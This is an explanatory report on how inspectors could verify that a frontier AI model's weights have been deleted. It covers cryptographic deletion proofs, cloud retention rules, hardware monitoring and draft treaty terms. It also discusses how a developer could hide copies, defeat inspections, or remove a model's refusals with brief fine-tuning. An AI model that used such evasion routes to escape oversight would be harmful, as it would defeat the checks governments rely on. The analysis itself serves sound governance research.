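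ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Microsoft says accredited firms perform sample audits of its certified services to attest that access is only for legitimate business purposes. Microsoft uses ISO 27018, which covers personal data in public clouds, and the related ISO 27701 to meet its privacy requirements. Weights are not normally personal data, so even a perfect privacy audit might not cover the systems that stored them.

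An inspector could ask for a more direct test. The developer would store a dummy 2 TB file under the same settings as the weights and then delete it. The provider's engineers would try to recover it, including from backups, after 30, 90 and 180 days. If they failed on day 180, that would be good evidence that the provider's deletion process works for files stored this way. It wouldn't show that the developer had deleted every copy of the real weights through that process.

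### Proving that a file is still there

Cryptographers have a good solution to the opposite problem, confirming that a cloud still holds a file intact. *Provable data possession*, which Ateniese and colleagues introduced, lets a customer check this without downloading the file. According to *Keyword-Based Delegable Proofs of Storage* (2017), the customer divides the file into segments, computes a short authentication tag for each one and uploads the tags with the file. To check the file later, the customer names some segments at random, and the server must reply with a proof computed from those segments and their tags.

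A few hundred segments are enough. If the server has lost 1% of the file, the chance that 460 random segments include a missing one is:

1 − 0.99^460 ≈ 99%

This number doesn't depend on the file's size. If the weights file had two million 1 MB segments, the customer would still need to check only 460 of them. In some versions, an outside auditor can do this check.

Random checks can miss a very small loss, though, and Sengupta and Ruj (2017), in *Cloud Data Auditing Using Proofs of Retrievability*, point out that even a small loss can matter. For example, a compressed file is useless without its compression table. A *proof of retrievability* addresses this by first applying an erasure code, which adds redundancy so that the file can be rebuilt from part of the coded version. If any 90% of the coded file is enough, the original is lost only if the server loses more than 10%, and 100 random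 checks would detect a loss of that size about 99.997% of the time.

These proofs would suit a rule that let a developer keep one sealed copy of a model under supervision. Inspectors could check every month that the copy was still there without handling the weights. They would first have to confirm that the sealed file contained the model's weights, because a developer could tag a file of zeros instead and still pass every check. *Proof-of-Retention* (2026) links such proofs to particular exchanges of data between organizations. If a developer had sent its weights to several clouds and evaluators, a similar record could show which of them still had their copies.

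Proofs of retrievability are poor evidence of deletion. A server that responds correctly must have access to the data, but a failed response doesn't show that the data is gone, because a developer could fail the test on purpose while keeping a copy of the weights.

### Why copying defeats any proof of absence

Coiteux-Roy and Wolf (2019) explain in *Proving Erasure* that a server cannot prove it kept no secret backup, because copying ordinary data is undetectable. Whatever test an inspector designs, if an honest developer can pass it by deleting its only copy of the weights, a dishonest developer can copy the weights to another drive beforehand and then do everything the honest one would, including sending the same commands, giving the same answers and destroying the same keys. The inspector sees the same thing in both cases, and so must either accept both developers or reject both.

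More computing power or better cryptography can't help an inspector tell whether a hidden copy remains, because everything the inspector can observe is the same either way. *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) notes that a deletion certificate for ordinary, non-quantum data can convince its recipient only that the sender deleted one copy. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) still treats the problem as unavoidable for ordinary encrypted files, because a malicious server can always copy them undetected.

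The argument depends on the assumptions that the developer could copy the data, had somewhere to put the copy and was not observed making it. Researchers have tried to remove each assumption.

### Quantum data that can't be copied

A particle of light can carry a bit in its polarization. In the rectilinear basis, horizontal stands for 0 and vertical for 1, while in the diagonal basis, the two diagonal directions stand for 0 and 1. Measuring the particle in the basis the sender used gives the right bit, but measuring it in the other basis gives a random bit and destroys the original. Quantum theory also rules out a machine that copies unknown states perfectly (the no-cloning principle).

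Coiteux-Roy and Wolf build a deletion test from these facts. The user encodes a message in the rectilinear basis and mixes in "trap bits" encoded in the diagonal basis, keeping their positions and values secret. To prove that it has erased the message, the server measures everything in the diagonal basis and announces the results. This measurement gives the correct values for the trap bits, which the user can check, and randomizes the message bits. If the server had already read the message in the rectilinear basis, it would have randomized the trap bits and would have to guess each one.

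If a million-bit message contains 1,000 traps, a server that reads everything would have to guess all 1,000 to pass the test, which is practically impossible. A server that secretly reads 10,000 positions hits about ten traps on average and passes roughly 0.7% of the time. But a server that reads only one position escapes detection about 1,999 times in 2,000. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf point out this leak and leave open how to fix it.

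Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, independently designed a stronger version for encrypted messages. They compare it to a locked safe. If Bob returns the safe unopened and has never had the key, Alice knows that he can't read the contents, even if he gets the key later. In their scheme, Bob instead measures the encrypted message and sends Alice an ordinary string of bits as his certificate, which gives her a similar assurance. *Can't Touch This* (2020) notes that the scheme needs a key as long as the message, so encrypting a 2 TB weights file this way would require a 2 TB key.

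Their guarantee holds only if Bob produces the certificate before he gets the key. If he had both the key and the encrypted message, he could read the message without disturbing it and still send a convincing certificate. *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2025) warns that schemes where the receiver has the key share this weakness, because a dishonest receiver can learn the secret and then issue a valid certificate. It proposes a defense that works only with some probability, and argues that a perfect one is impossible.

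Later papers have extended certified deletion. *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) gives a general method for adding it to many kinds of encryption. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* lets a customer with no quantum equipment upload the data. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) concerns certificates that anyone can check, which would suit inspectors who were not party to the original upload. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines public checking with encrypted data whose size grows only in proportion to the message.

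Quantum encoding doesn't help confirm the deletion of a model that already exists. Training stores the weights as ordinary numbers in memory, so the developer could copy them before encoding them, and the encoding would protect only the encoded copy. Running the model would also require converting the weights back to ordinary numbers, since today's AI chips can't compute on quantum data.

Certified deletion might one day help with copies that a developer gives others to store without the key, but even there the size of the files is a serious obstacle. A scheme that used just one quantum bit per bit of data would need 16 trillion quantum bits for a 2 TB file, far more than any existing quantum memory can hold.

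### Filling storage so that nothing else fits

Another approach is to leave the developer no room to store a copy. In a *proof of secure erasure*, a verifier makes a device fill its whole memory with random data, then checks that the data is there. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that holds all of it has no room for anything else. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) formalizes this by requiring that, at some step, the device's memory holds the same data as the verifier's, and that this data is as large as the device's entire writable memory.

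*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents protocols for small connected devices that may contain malware. In the simplest one, the verifier sends enough random data to fill the device, then asks for randomly chosen blocks one at a time, each with a strict time limit. Without the limit, a cheating device could send the random data to a helper elsewhere, keep its own memory free, and ask the helper for each answer. Earlier protocols ruled this out by assuming that the device was cut off from the outside world, for example inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The 2024 protocols assume only that the helper is too far away to answer in time.

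The large cloud providers store data in quantities that no one designed these protocols for. Filling one exabyte (EB) over a connection of one terabit per second would take:

10^18 bytes × 8 = 8 × 10^18 bits

8 × 10^18 bits ÷ 10^12 bits per second = 8 million seconds ≈ 93 days

The weights would take up very little of that space:

2 TB ÷ 1 EB = 0.000002

A developer that left two millionths of the space unfilled could therefore keep the entire model. To have a 99% chance of detecting this, the verifier would need about 2.3 million random checks, which is feasible because it can check many drives at once. But Bursuc and colleagues prove only that their more efficient protocol erases all but a small proportion of memory. If that proportion were one part in 100,000, 10 TB of an exabyte could go unerased, enough for five copies of the model.

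The more efficient protocol would fill the drives faster because the verifier sends a short seed, from which each device computes the data itself. With an ordinary random-number generator, a cheating device could keep only the seed and recompute any block on request. Bursuc and colleagues instead link the blocks in a graph so that recomputing a missing one takes too long. If every drive in the exabyte filled itself at the same time, the job would take about as long as overwriting one drive, or 28 hours for a 30 TB disk. Nobody appears to have tried this on anything but small devices.

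Hard disks also weaken the time limit. A disk needs roughly 10 milliseconds to find a block, so the verifier has to allow at least that long. Light travels about 2,000 km through optical fiber in 10 milliseconds, so a helper with fast memory could receive the request and answer in time from almost 1,000 km away. The limit works much better for memory chips, which respond far faster.

Flash drives also have the hidden areas described earlier. With 124 GB hidden in each drive, a developer who modified the software on 17 drives could hide a complete 2 TB model and still pass the test. *Security of IoT Device* (2022) concludes that reading every physical block is the most reliable way to check a flash drive, but that it takes too much time and money to recommend.

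In a working cloud, the provider would also have to move other customers' data off the disks before the test, and the weights could move with it. The test is more practical on a machine that serves only the model. At one terabit per second, filling the 1,536 GB of chip memory in one of the example's serving machines would take about 12 seconds. But a successful test shows only that nothing else remains in the storage the verifier has filled. A copy on one undeclared 2 TB drive would go undetected, however much storage the verifier fills. Bursuc and colleagues also caution that their protocols are not data erasure tools, since they don't aim to prevent laboratory recovery of what the memory held before.

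### Verifiable deletion in the cloud

Some researchers have designed ways for a cloud provider to prove that it has deleted a customer's file. These schemes generally assume that the customer wants the file gone and the provider might be careless. For such a customer, *Combining Usability and Privacy Protection in Free-Access Public Cloud Storage Servers* (Sanchez-Gomez, Diaz and Arroyo, 2016) favors encrypting files before upload, so that the provider never has the key and the customer can later destroy it. If the customer is a developer that might want to keep its model, confirming deletion this way depends on knowing what the developer did with the key.

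In *IoT Expunge*, Panwar, Sharma and colleagues (2020) worked with WiFi records from a university campus, which the cloud must delete after a set time. Anyone affected can check a proof that the cloud has made the data irrecoverable, without relying on a central authority. But they assume that the data exists on only one storage device. They call finding and clearing all replicas and caches a significant separate problem and don't attempt it, although it is most of the work of deleting data from cloud storage.

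*Accelerating Secure and Verifiable Data Deletion in Cloud Storage* (Li and Ni, 2023) describes a scheme in which replicas matter less because deletion destroys a key. The provider encrypts each file inside an enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor, and keeps the key there. The customer checks random blocks to confirm that the stored file is encrypted. To delete the file, the provider destroys the enclave and the key with it, which makes every encrypted replica unreadable. The provider also puts down a deposit under a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, and loses part of the deposit if the customer can prove that the encrypted file has leaked.

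The scheme relies on the provider not keeping a copy of the file, which it receives unencrypted and could copy before the enclave does anything. The deposit doesn't cover such a copy, since the customer can claim the deposit only with the encrypted version. A power failure would normally wipe an enclave, so a provider that wanted to avoid losing customers' files would presumably back up the key, and the backup would then need deleting too.

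*PIR-DSN* (2025) uses a public blockchain for a storage network run by many independent operators. When someone deletes a file, the operator removes its identifier from the index of file locations and records a proof on the blockchain. Anyone can check that the entry is gone and that other files' entries haven't changed. This proves logical deletion but gives no assurance that the operator has wiped the disk.

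*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) addresses data that a program derives from other data. AI agents often summarize what users tell them, so deleting a user's message leaves its contents in the summaries. The paper's system, Linera, makes the key for each summary depend on the keys for the messages it draws on. Erasing one message's key makes everything derived from that message unreadable, including copies in backups that nobody has located. In one test, an attacker with every stored file and the system's current keys recovered 70 of 71 forgotten secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each item had its own key, and none with Linera.

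A developer could protect model files the same way, so that destroying the key to an original model also made its post-trained and rounded versions unreadable. That would make an honest deletion far more thorough. But Ameur and colleagues assume that the attacker has not seen the secret keys before the deletion, and they note that no storage scheme can address data copied out of the system earlier. A developer that runs its own models has had access to the keys and could have copied the files before deleting them.

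### Recording copies as they happen

The remaining option is to track the weights from the start. Many server processors and AI chips now offer a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), which isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can issue a signed statement of what is running inside. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses TEEs to run safety tests on a model without exposing its weights. The TEE computes a hash of the model, and if it also rounds the weights to lower precision, it publishes a signed record linking the original's hash to the new file's. An inspector could use such records to recognize reduced-precision copies. However, a signed statement covers only the machine that issued it, and other machines could hold the same model.

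Destroying the keys would be much more convincing if the weights had never existed unencrypted outside TEEs, even during training. But the developer would often have physical control of the machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend toward TEEs that have very low overhead but are less resistant to physical attack. That may be a reasonable trade for a bank renting machines in someone else's data center, but a developer that wanted to extract its own weights could take its time dismantling a machine.

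*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing network taps on every data line between an AI cluster and the outside world to compute hashes of everything that passes. An auditor could later pick any hash and require the developer to produce the matching data for checking in a separate, privacy-preserving facility. If that data included the weights, the developer would have to either reveal them or fail to produce it. A special gateway would block hidden signals, such as those encoded in the timing of messages. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

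At 400 gigabits per second, 2 TB would take 40 seconds to leave a cluster. The taps would record that transfer but miss a drive that someone carried out of the building, which guards and searches would have to catch. The small size of the weights makes this harder than most AI monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which considers rules on large-scale AI development, includes checking 90% of a frontier model's training data in its scope, but not necessarily checking all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with very little computing. A rule that every copy of a model must be gone is similarly strict.

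The taps would also need to be in place before training produced anything worth copying. No frontier developer is publicly known to have trained a model behind them, so there is no known record of this kind to check for existing models.

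## Confirming deletion of weights under an international agreement

No one has a complete record of where today's frontier weights have gone, so an inspector who had to confirm that a named model no longer exists would have to start from what its developer declared and look for gaps. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one may take a lot of evidence of different kinds. They consider it "extremely difficult" to show credibly that nobody has copied data.

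Inspectors usually rely on declarations, a separate search for omissions, and accounting for an input whose total they know. Accounting suits AI chips, because every hour of chip time that a state can explain leaves less for secret work. It doesn't suit storage, because even a small amount of unexplained space could hold many copies of a model's weights. Confirming deletion therefore depends on declarations and the search for omissions.

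### A procedure in six stages

The procedure in this table combines the cloud providers' published rules with practices from arms control, and no single source proposes it.

| Stage | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare and fingerprint every copy | Which copies the developer admits to having | Copies missing from the list |
| 2. Stop new backups and replication | Automatic processes no longer add copies | Copies that someone makes by hand |
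| 3. Lift locks and holds | Which copies can go at once, and when the rest can | Locks in undisclosed accounts |
| 4. Delete the files and destroy the keys | The declared files have left the normal listings, and their keys are due for destruction | Backups, files under other keys, copies outside the encrypted systems |
| 5. Wait for the last copy to expire | The provider has had the time it says it needs | Provider errors, and restores during the wait |
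| 6. Inspect records and try to restore | Engineers can't recover the declared copies from the systems they tested | Any copy outside those systems |

The developer's declaration would list each copy's location and holder, the key that encrypts it, any lock on it, and a hash of the file. The hash identifies the file without revealing the weights, but the inspector also needs to know that the file contains the named model. One way to check is to run the file on test questions in a data center that both sides have examined, and compare its answers with those of the model the public used. Harack and colleagues propose such a facility for checks on sensitive material.

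A list of every place that holds a frontier model would help thieves as well as inspectors. Harack and colleagues describe cryptographic escrow, in which the developer commits to a full list that it can't alter later and others can't read, then reveals individual entries when an inspector asks. They warn that the developer could lie in the list unless the inspector picks entries at random or on suspicion. Even then, checking entries can only expose false ones, not copies the developer left out.

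To look for omissions from the list, inspectors can use records that the developer made for other reasons, such as storage bills, supply agreements with cloud companies, and logs of checkpoint saves. The inspectors' own organization may also belong on the list. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, states must give the agreement's technical body checkpoints of monitored models on request, so that body could hold copies.

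Timing is a bigger problem for weights than for hardware. Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days to register their larger chip clusters and require 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. A developer can write its weights to tape in under an hour and a half, so it could make a private copy long before a 120-day deadline. An order to stop copying would have to take effect immediately, and even then the negotiations would have given the developer plenty of warning.

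To stop new copies, the developer has to switch off backup schedules, replication rules and automatic checkpoint archiving wherever the weights are stored. It should also keep its access logs longer than usual, since some might otherwise expire before the final inspection.

Some locks on stored copies can't be lifted early. For those copies, the developer can record the end date or destroy the encryption key. States could avoid the problem by agreeing in advance to ban long locks on frontier weights. Harack and colleagues cite a precedent for restricting an ordinary practice because it makes checking harder. START, a 1991 US–Soviet nuclear arms treaty, required each side to broadcast its missile test data unencrypted so that the other could read it.

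Deletion should begin with the machines that run the model, because they hold decrypted weights. Once those machines are off and their drives wiped, the developer can delete the stored files and schedule the destruction of the keys. In the earlier inventory of one model's copies, 103 files remained at this point, and nine of them were held by outside clouds, a government site and evaluators. Each of these holders would have to delete its own files, ideally with an inspector present.

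Under Scher and colleagues' rule for chips, a broken or retired chip counts as a working one until the agreement's technical body has certified its destruction. The same rule would work well for weights, with a declared copy counting as existing until the developer produced evidence that it was gone.

### How long to wait

For each copy, let *e* be the day by which the provider must have removed the data, and *k* the day by which the key will be gone from every system. The copy becomes unreadable on the earlier of the two days, and the inspector has to wait for the slowest copy:

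waiting time = the largest value of min(*e*, *k*) over all copies

Suppose a developer on Google Cloud deletes three copies on day 0. A key that it manages itself protects two of them, and Google's default keys protect the third:

| Copy | Data gone by (*e*) | Key gone by (*k*) | Unreadable by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main file, with the default soft delete period | Day 187 | Day 75 | Day 75 |
| Monthly backup that stays until it expires after a year | Day 544 | Day 75 | Day 75 |
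| Disk snapshot under Google's default keys | Day 180 | No date | Day 180 |

The snapshot alone delays the inspection by 105 days. If the developer had also protected it with its own key, the inspection could have taken place on day 75. The calculation assumes nobody kept another copy of the key. On AWS or Azure, where an open account has no such final dates, the agreement would have to set them.

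At the end of the wait, the provider's engineers would try to restore the weights from every system that once held them. A successful restore would create a new copy of the model, so they should work on an isolated machine that the inspector can wipe afterwards. The inspector would also ask the developer to explain every time the weights were read after the declaration. If all the restores fail and the inspector finds the explanations credible, the inspector can certify that the declared copies are gone from the disclosed systems and that a search found no others.

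### Lagging backups and deliberate retention

Suppose two developers go through all six stages. One is honest but forgets a monthly backup, which an inspector finds on day 200. The other copied its weights to a portable drive before signing anything.

Providers' published deletion periods are very useful when the developer is honest. An inspector who finds a leftover copy can use them to work out that a year-old backup schedule explains why it remains, who can delete it, and how long the provider may take to do so. Access logs should show whether anyone has opened it. But the published periods don't help the inspector find weights that a dishonest developer has copied to a portable drive. That developer may look better in the inspection than an honest one, because it can delete its official backups at once without losing the weights.

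Some illustrative numbers show how little a clean inspection proves. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer has deliberately kept a copy. Inspections find nothing unexpected in 95% of honest cases and 90% of dishonest ones. After a clean inspection, the chance of a hidden copy is:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 19%

An unexpected leftover is weak evidence too:

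(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 33%

On these numbers, a verifier that treated every leftover as proof of cheating would be wrong two times out of three. False accusations could have serious consequences, since the MIRI draft allows states to respond to serious violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, military action. The draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain it. A developer that had declared its backup schedule could probably explain a leftover copy in time, while one that hadn't might still be working out which system made it.

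Refusing access is also ambiguous evidence. Harack and colleagues write that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers. The obstruction contributed to a US and British bombing campaign in 1998, yet inspectors who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles of banned weapons. A developer might likewise keep inspectors out to protect its trade secrets.

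Evidence that distinguishes an honest developer from a dishonest one has to come from outside the storage system, for example from interviews, intelligence or network records. If such evidence exposed half of the dishonest developers that would otherwise pass, a clean result would lower the probability that a developer is dishonest from 20% to about 11%. Harack and colleagues point out that if a cheat had a 20% chance of evading one check and a 5% chance of evading another, independent check, it would evade both only 1% of the time. But independence is hard to achieve here. One trusted engineer who copies the weights from a serving machine could escape both the storage logs and the interviews.

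Researchers disagree about how much insiders can help verify an agreement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective for checking a wide range of claims. Scher and colleagues would offer whistleblowers asylum and void contracts that stop them from speaking. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful, because a state can hide a violation from everyone in the program, choose loyal staff, or threaten their families. They assume such programs can help in open settings, such as academic research, but not with militaries or secret government projects.

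It therefore matters who is hiding the copy. If a company keeps a model against its own government's wishes, that government can search offices, question employees and prosecute. If the government itself wants the copy, it can use these powers to obstruct the verifier.

### Three answers to existing models

A treaty could require developers to delete dangerous models and rely on audits and witnessed key destruction to verify the deletion. Nobody would have to guard a destroyed model, and a future government couldn't revive it. States have agreed to destroy specific assets before. According to Scher and colleagues, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed by name the warships that its members had to scrap. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. These cases are good evidence that states will accept such a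 duty, but not that anyone could verify it for weights, which are much easier to copy secretly than battleships.

Much of the literature on verifying AI agreements focuses on chips rather than weights. Scher and Thiergart consider three example goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips aren't training a large model, and confirming that a safety evaluation tested the right model. None of these requires a model's deletion. MIRI explains in the summary of its draft that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, but that the AI chip supply chain has a few bottlenecks. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those using machines from one Dutch supplier, ASML. On this view, a hidden copy of the weights matters less if its owner can't get enough chips to use it.

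MIRI's draft relies on chip monitoring and lets people keep using existing models, but limits further development. It treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and prohibits runs above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train by mid-2025. Because the weights of many of these models are public, they think states can prevent large modifications to them but can't stop people from using them. Monitored data centers may keep running old models if inspectors can confirm that the chips aren't doing prohibited work. Otherwise the chips must stay off.

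The draft's training article also does not require anyone to destroy the checkpoints from a training run above the limit. A state that discovers such a run must report and halt it, and the run can resume only with approval. A developer caught 90% of the way through a prohibited run could therefore keep a mostly trained model.

Scher and colleagues based their approach on the models of August 2025. They thought it was not obvious that those models were capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. They accept that a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running would require controls on use as well as training, and that these would be more invasive. Leaving existing models in use therefore becomes riskier as developers finish more capable models before an agreement takes effect.

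### What a hidden copy is worth

Anyone who relies on monitoring chips has to consider how few chips a finished model needs. The MIRI draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, a measure based on Nvidia's H100 AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose computing speed as their measure because it largely determines how long training takes. To run a finished model, however, the chips also need enough memory to hold it. An H100 has 80 GB:

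16 × 80 GB = 1,280 GB

A model with one trillion weights takes up 1,000 GB at one byte per weight. It would fit on the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, with 280 GB left for working data.

A cluster that size would be slow but useful. If a model uses all its weights for every token, each token takes roughly two operations per weight, or 2 × 10^12 in total. Sixteen H100s can perform 15,840 × 10^12 operations per second:

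15,840 × 10^12 ÷ (2 × 10^12) ≈ 7,900 tokens per second

Real systems run well below the theoretical speed. At a tenth of it, the cluster could still run about 40 conversations at once, each continuously producing 20 tokens per second. Many recent models would run faster because they use only some of their weights for each token.

Training the same model again on that hardware would be out of the question. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s running at half their full speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Extending their assumptions gives:

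| Computation used to train the model | Retraining on 16 H100s | Retraining on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 3 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 20 years | 28 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 200 years | 12 days |

These times leave out data preparation, failed runs and the need for skilled staff, and they assume that large clusters are as efficient as small ones. Still, a hidden copy is clearly much more useful to someone with few chips than to someone with many. A group with 16 chips could not realistically rebuild a 10^25 FLOP model, while a state with a secret data center of 100,000 chips could do it in little more than a day, so keeping the old weights would save the state little computing time.

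Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. If chip monitoring works, most people who want to cheat will have only small clusters. This makes it harder for them to benefit from a hidden copy of old weights at scale, but it also gives them a stronger reason to keep one, because they have no other way to get such a model.

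The value of a copy normally falls over time as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability drops threefold each year. After five years, matching a model that originally took 10^26 FLOP would require:

10^26 ÷ 3^5 ≈ 4 × 10^23 FLOP

That is below the draft's limit for new training, so a developer could apply to build an equivalent model legally. But the draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient. If the ban worked, a hidden copy would keep its value for longer.

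A company that wanted to sell access to a hidden model would gain almost nothing from 40 conversations, and its customers would expose it. An intelligence service or a criminal group might gain a great deal from 40 instances of a model that is good at breaking into computers. Either could also train the model further, since the draft requires no approval for runs below 10^22 FLOP. A week of training on 16 chips would probably be enough to remove a model's refusals.

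Scher and Thiergart suggest training models to refuse to violate international agreements. They think this may be feasible for current systems after a few years' work. But MIRI notes in its March 2026 summary of their report that no existing defense can stop a determined attacker with access to the weights from bypassing such rules.

Larger clusters are supervised, but the supervision may not reveal which model they are running. Scher and Thiergart find it especially promising to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another and slow links to everything else. They could then run a model that answers users' questions but could not take part in a large training run. But they would run a retained model just as well as a permitted one.

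To catch it, inspectors would need to know which models the chips have loaded. Harack and colleagues suggest two ideas for future work. In the first, the hardware would keep a permanent ledger of the fingerprint of every model that enters its memory. In the second, chips would receive surprise calculations, with perhaps 50 milliseconds to answer, that only a chip with the declared model already loaded could finish in time.

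A list of permitted models would be more useful for confirming deletion than a list of banned ones. If the ledger only had to exclude the deleted model's fingerprint, the developer could round the weights slightly to get a new fingerprint. A registry that required an entry for every model would expose the rounded copy as unregistered. The registry would have to cover even the most secretive facilities. Scher and colleagues allow less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites such as those of intelligence agencies, which are also the most likely places for a government to hide a copy.

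Finding the stored file would be harder than catching someone running the model. Under the MIRI draft, a state must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a formal request, and officials may search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. A developer could destroy the evidence well before the deadline by overwriting the file or deleting its encryption key, though this would also eliminate that copy of the weights.

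### Interim measures

Between the delete request and the last expiry date, the developer or the provider may still be able to restore the model. An agreement could require both to give notice of any restore from a system that once held the weights, and require the provider to send inspectors an automatic alert when a restore starts. The alert would depend on the provider's honesty, but it would help detect a restore by a developer acting alone.

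Tape cartridges are easier to guard. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, uses more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras worldwide, according to Scher and colleagues. Inspectors could seal a shelf of cartridges in the same way, but not the tapes in a busy robotic library that also serves other customers.

If a court has ordered a developer to preserve a copy of the weights, neither the inspected state nor the verifier should be able to open it alone. Harack and colleagues propose data center gateways that encrypt all traffic with keys from both sides. The same approach could protect the preserved copy, with each side holding one of the two keys needed to decrypt it. An inspector would have to watch the encryption, because the developer could otherwise keep an unencrypted copy too.

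States could also restrict the developer's chips until the last backup expires. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors may keep chips off when they can't confirm what the chips are doing, and a deletion agreement could apply that rule to clusters that used to run the deleted model. A developer without other chips would then gain little from restoring a backup. The restriction would be expensive for a company that uses the same clusters to serve its other models. Connection limits and a registry of permitted models would cost less, but the technology isn't ready.

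Interim measures should continue if a state leaves the agreement. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. If a state gave notice on the day a developer deleted its weights, a backup with a year's retention would expire at almost the same time as the state's obligations. With a two-year retention lock, the developer would keep a complete copy of the model for a year after the state had left. States could prevent this by agreeing that the duty to delete and the related inspections continue after withdrawal.

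### When the verifier's own state hosts the provider

AWS, Microsoft and Google are all American companies. If US inspectors had to confirm that a foreign developer had deleted its weights from one of them, they would have unusually good access, because their government could demand the provider's records under US law. The developer's government would see this as a danger, because the United States could also order the provider, possibly in secret, to keep a backup, and so obtain the model it had demanded the developer delete.

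The developer can protect itself by keeping its encryption key outside the provider's systems and destroying the key before inspectors learn where the copies of the weights are. The provider could then hand over only unreadable data. But this leaves the verifier with the weakest evidence. An inspector from a country that both sides trust could watch the key being destroyed, though the inspector could not rule out that someone had copied it earlier.

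A different problem arises when the cloud provider and the developer come from the same country. Chinese inspectors checking an American developer would depend on records from American cloud providers, and a US government that wanted to keep the model could order those companies to stay silent.

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would each run their own verification effort and receive all the information that the technical body collects. Inspectors for a suspected site would need approval from both the inspected state and the state that requested the visit. A special inspection would also require the consent of every member of the governing council, which would initially consist of only the United States and China, so either could block such an inspection of its own data centers.

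Harack and colleagues suggest that states start with third-party inspectors and move to direct inspection by the other side as trust grows. Taiwan's nuclear inspections are a precedent for a three-way arrangement. Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections of its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar agreement between the developer's state, the provider's home state and an international inspectorate could set in advance who may see the provider's backup records, prohibit secret preservation orders for the named model, and require the provider to report to all three at the same time. The home state could still break the agreement in secret, so a rival state would probably demand chip monitoring as well.
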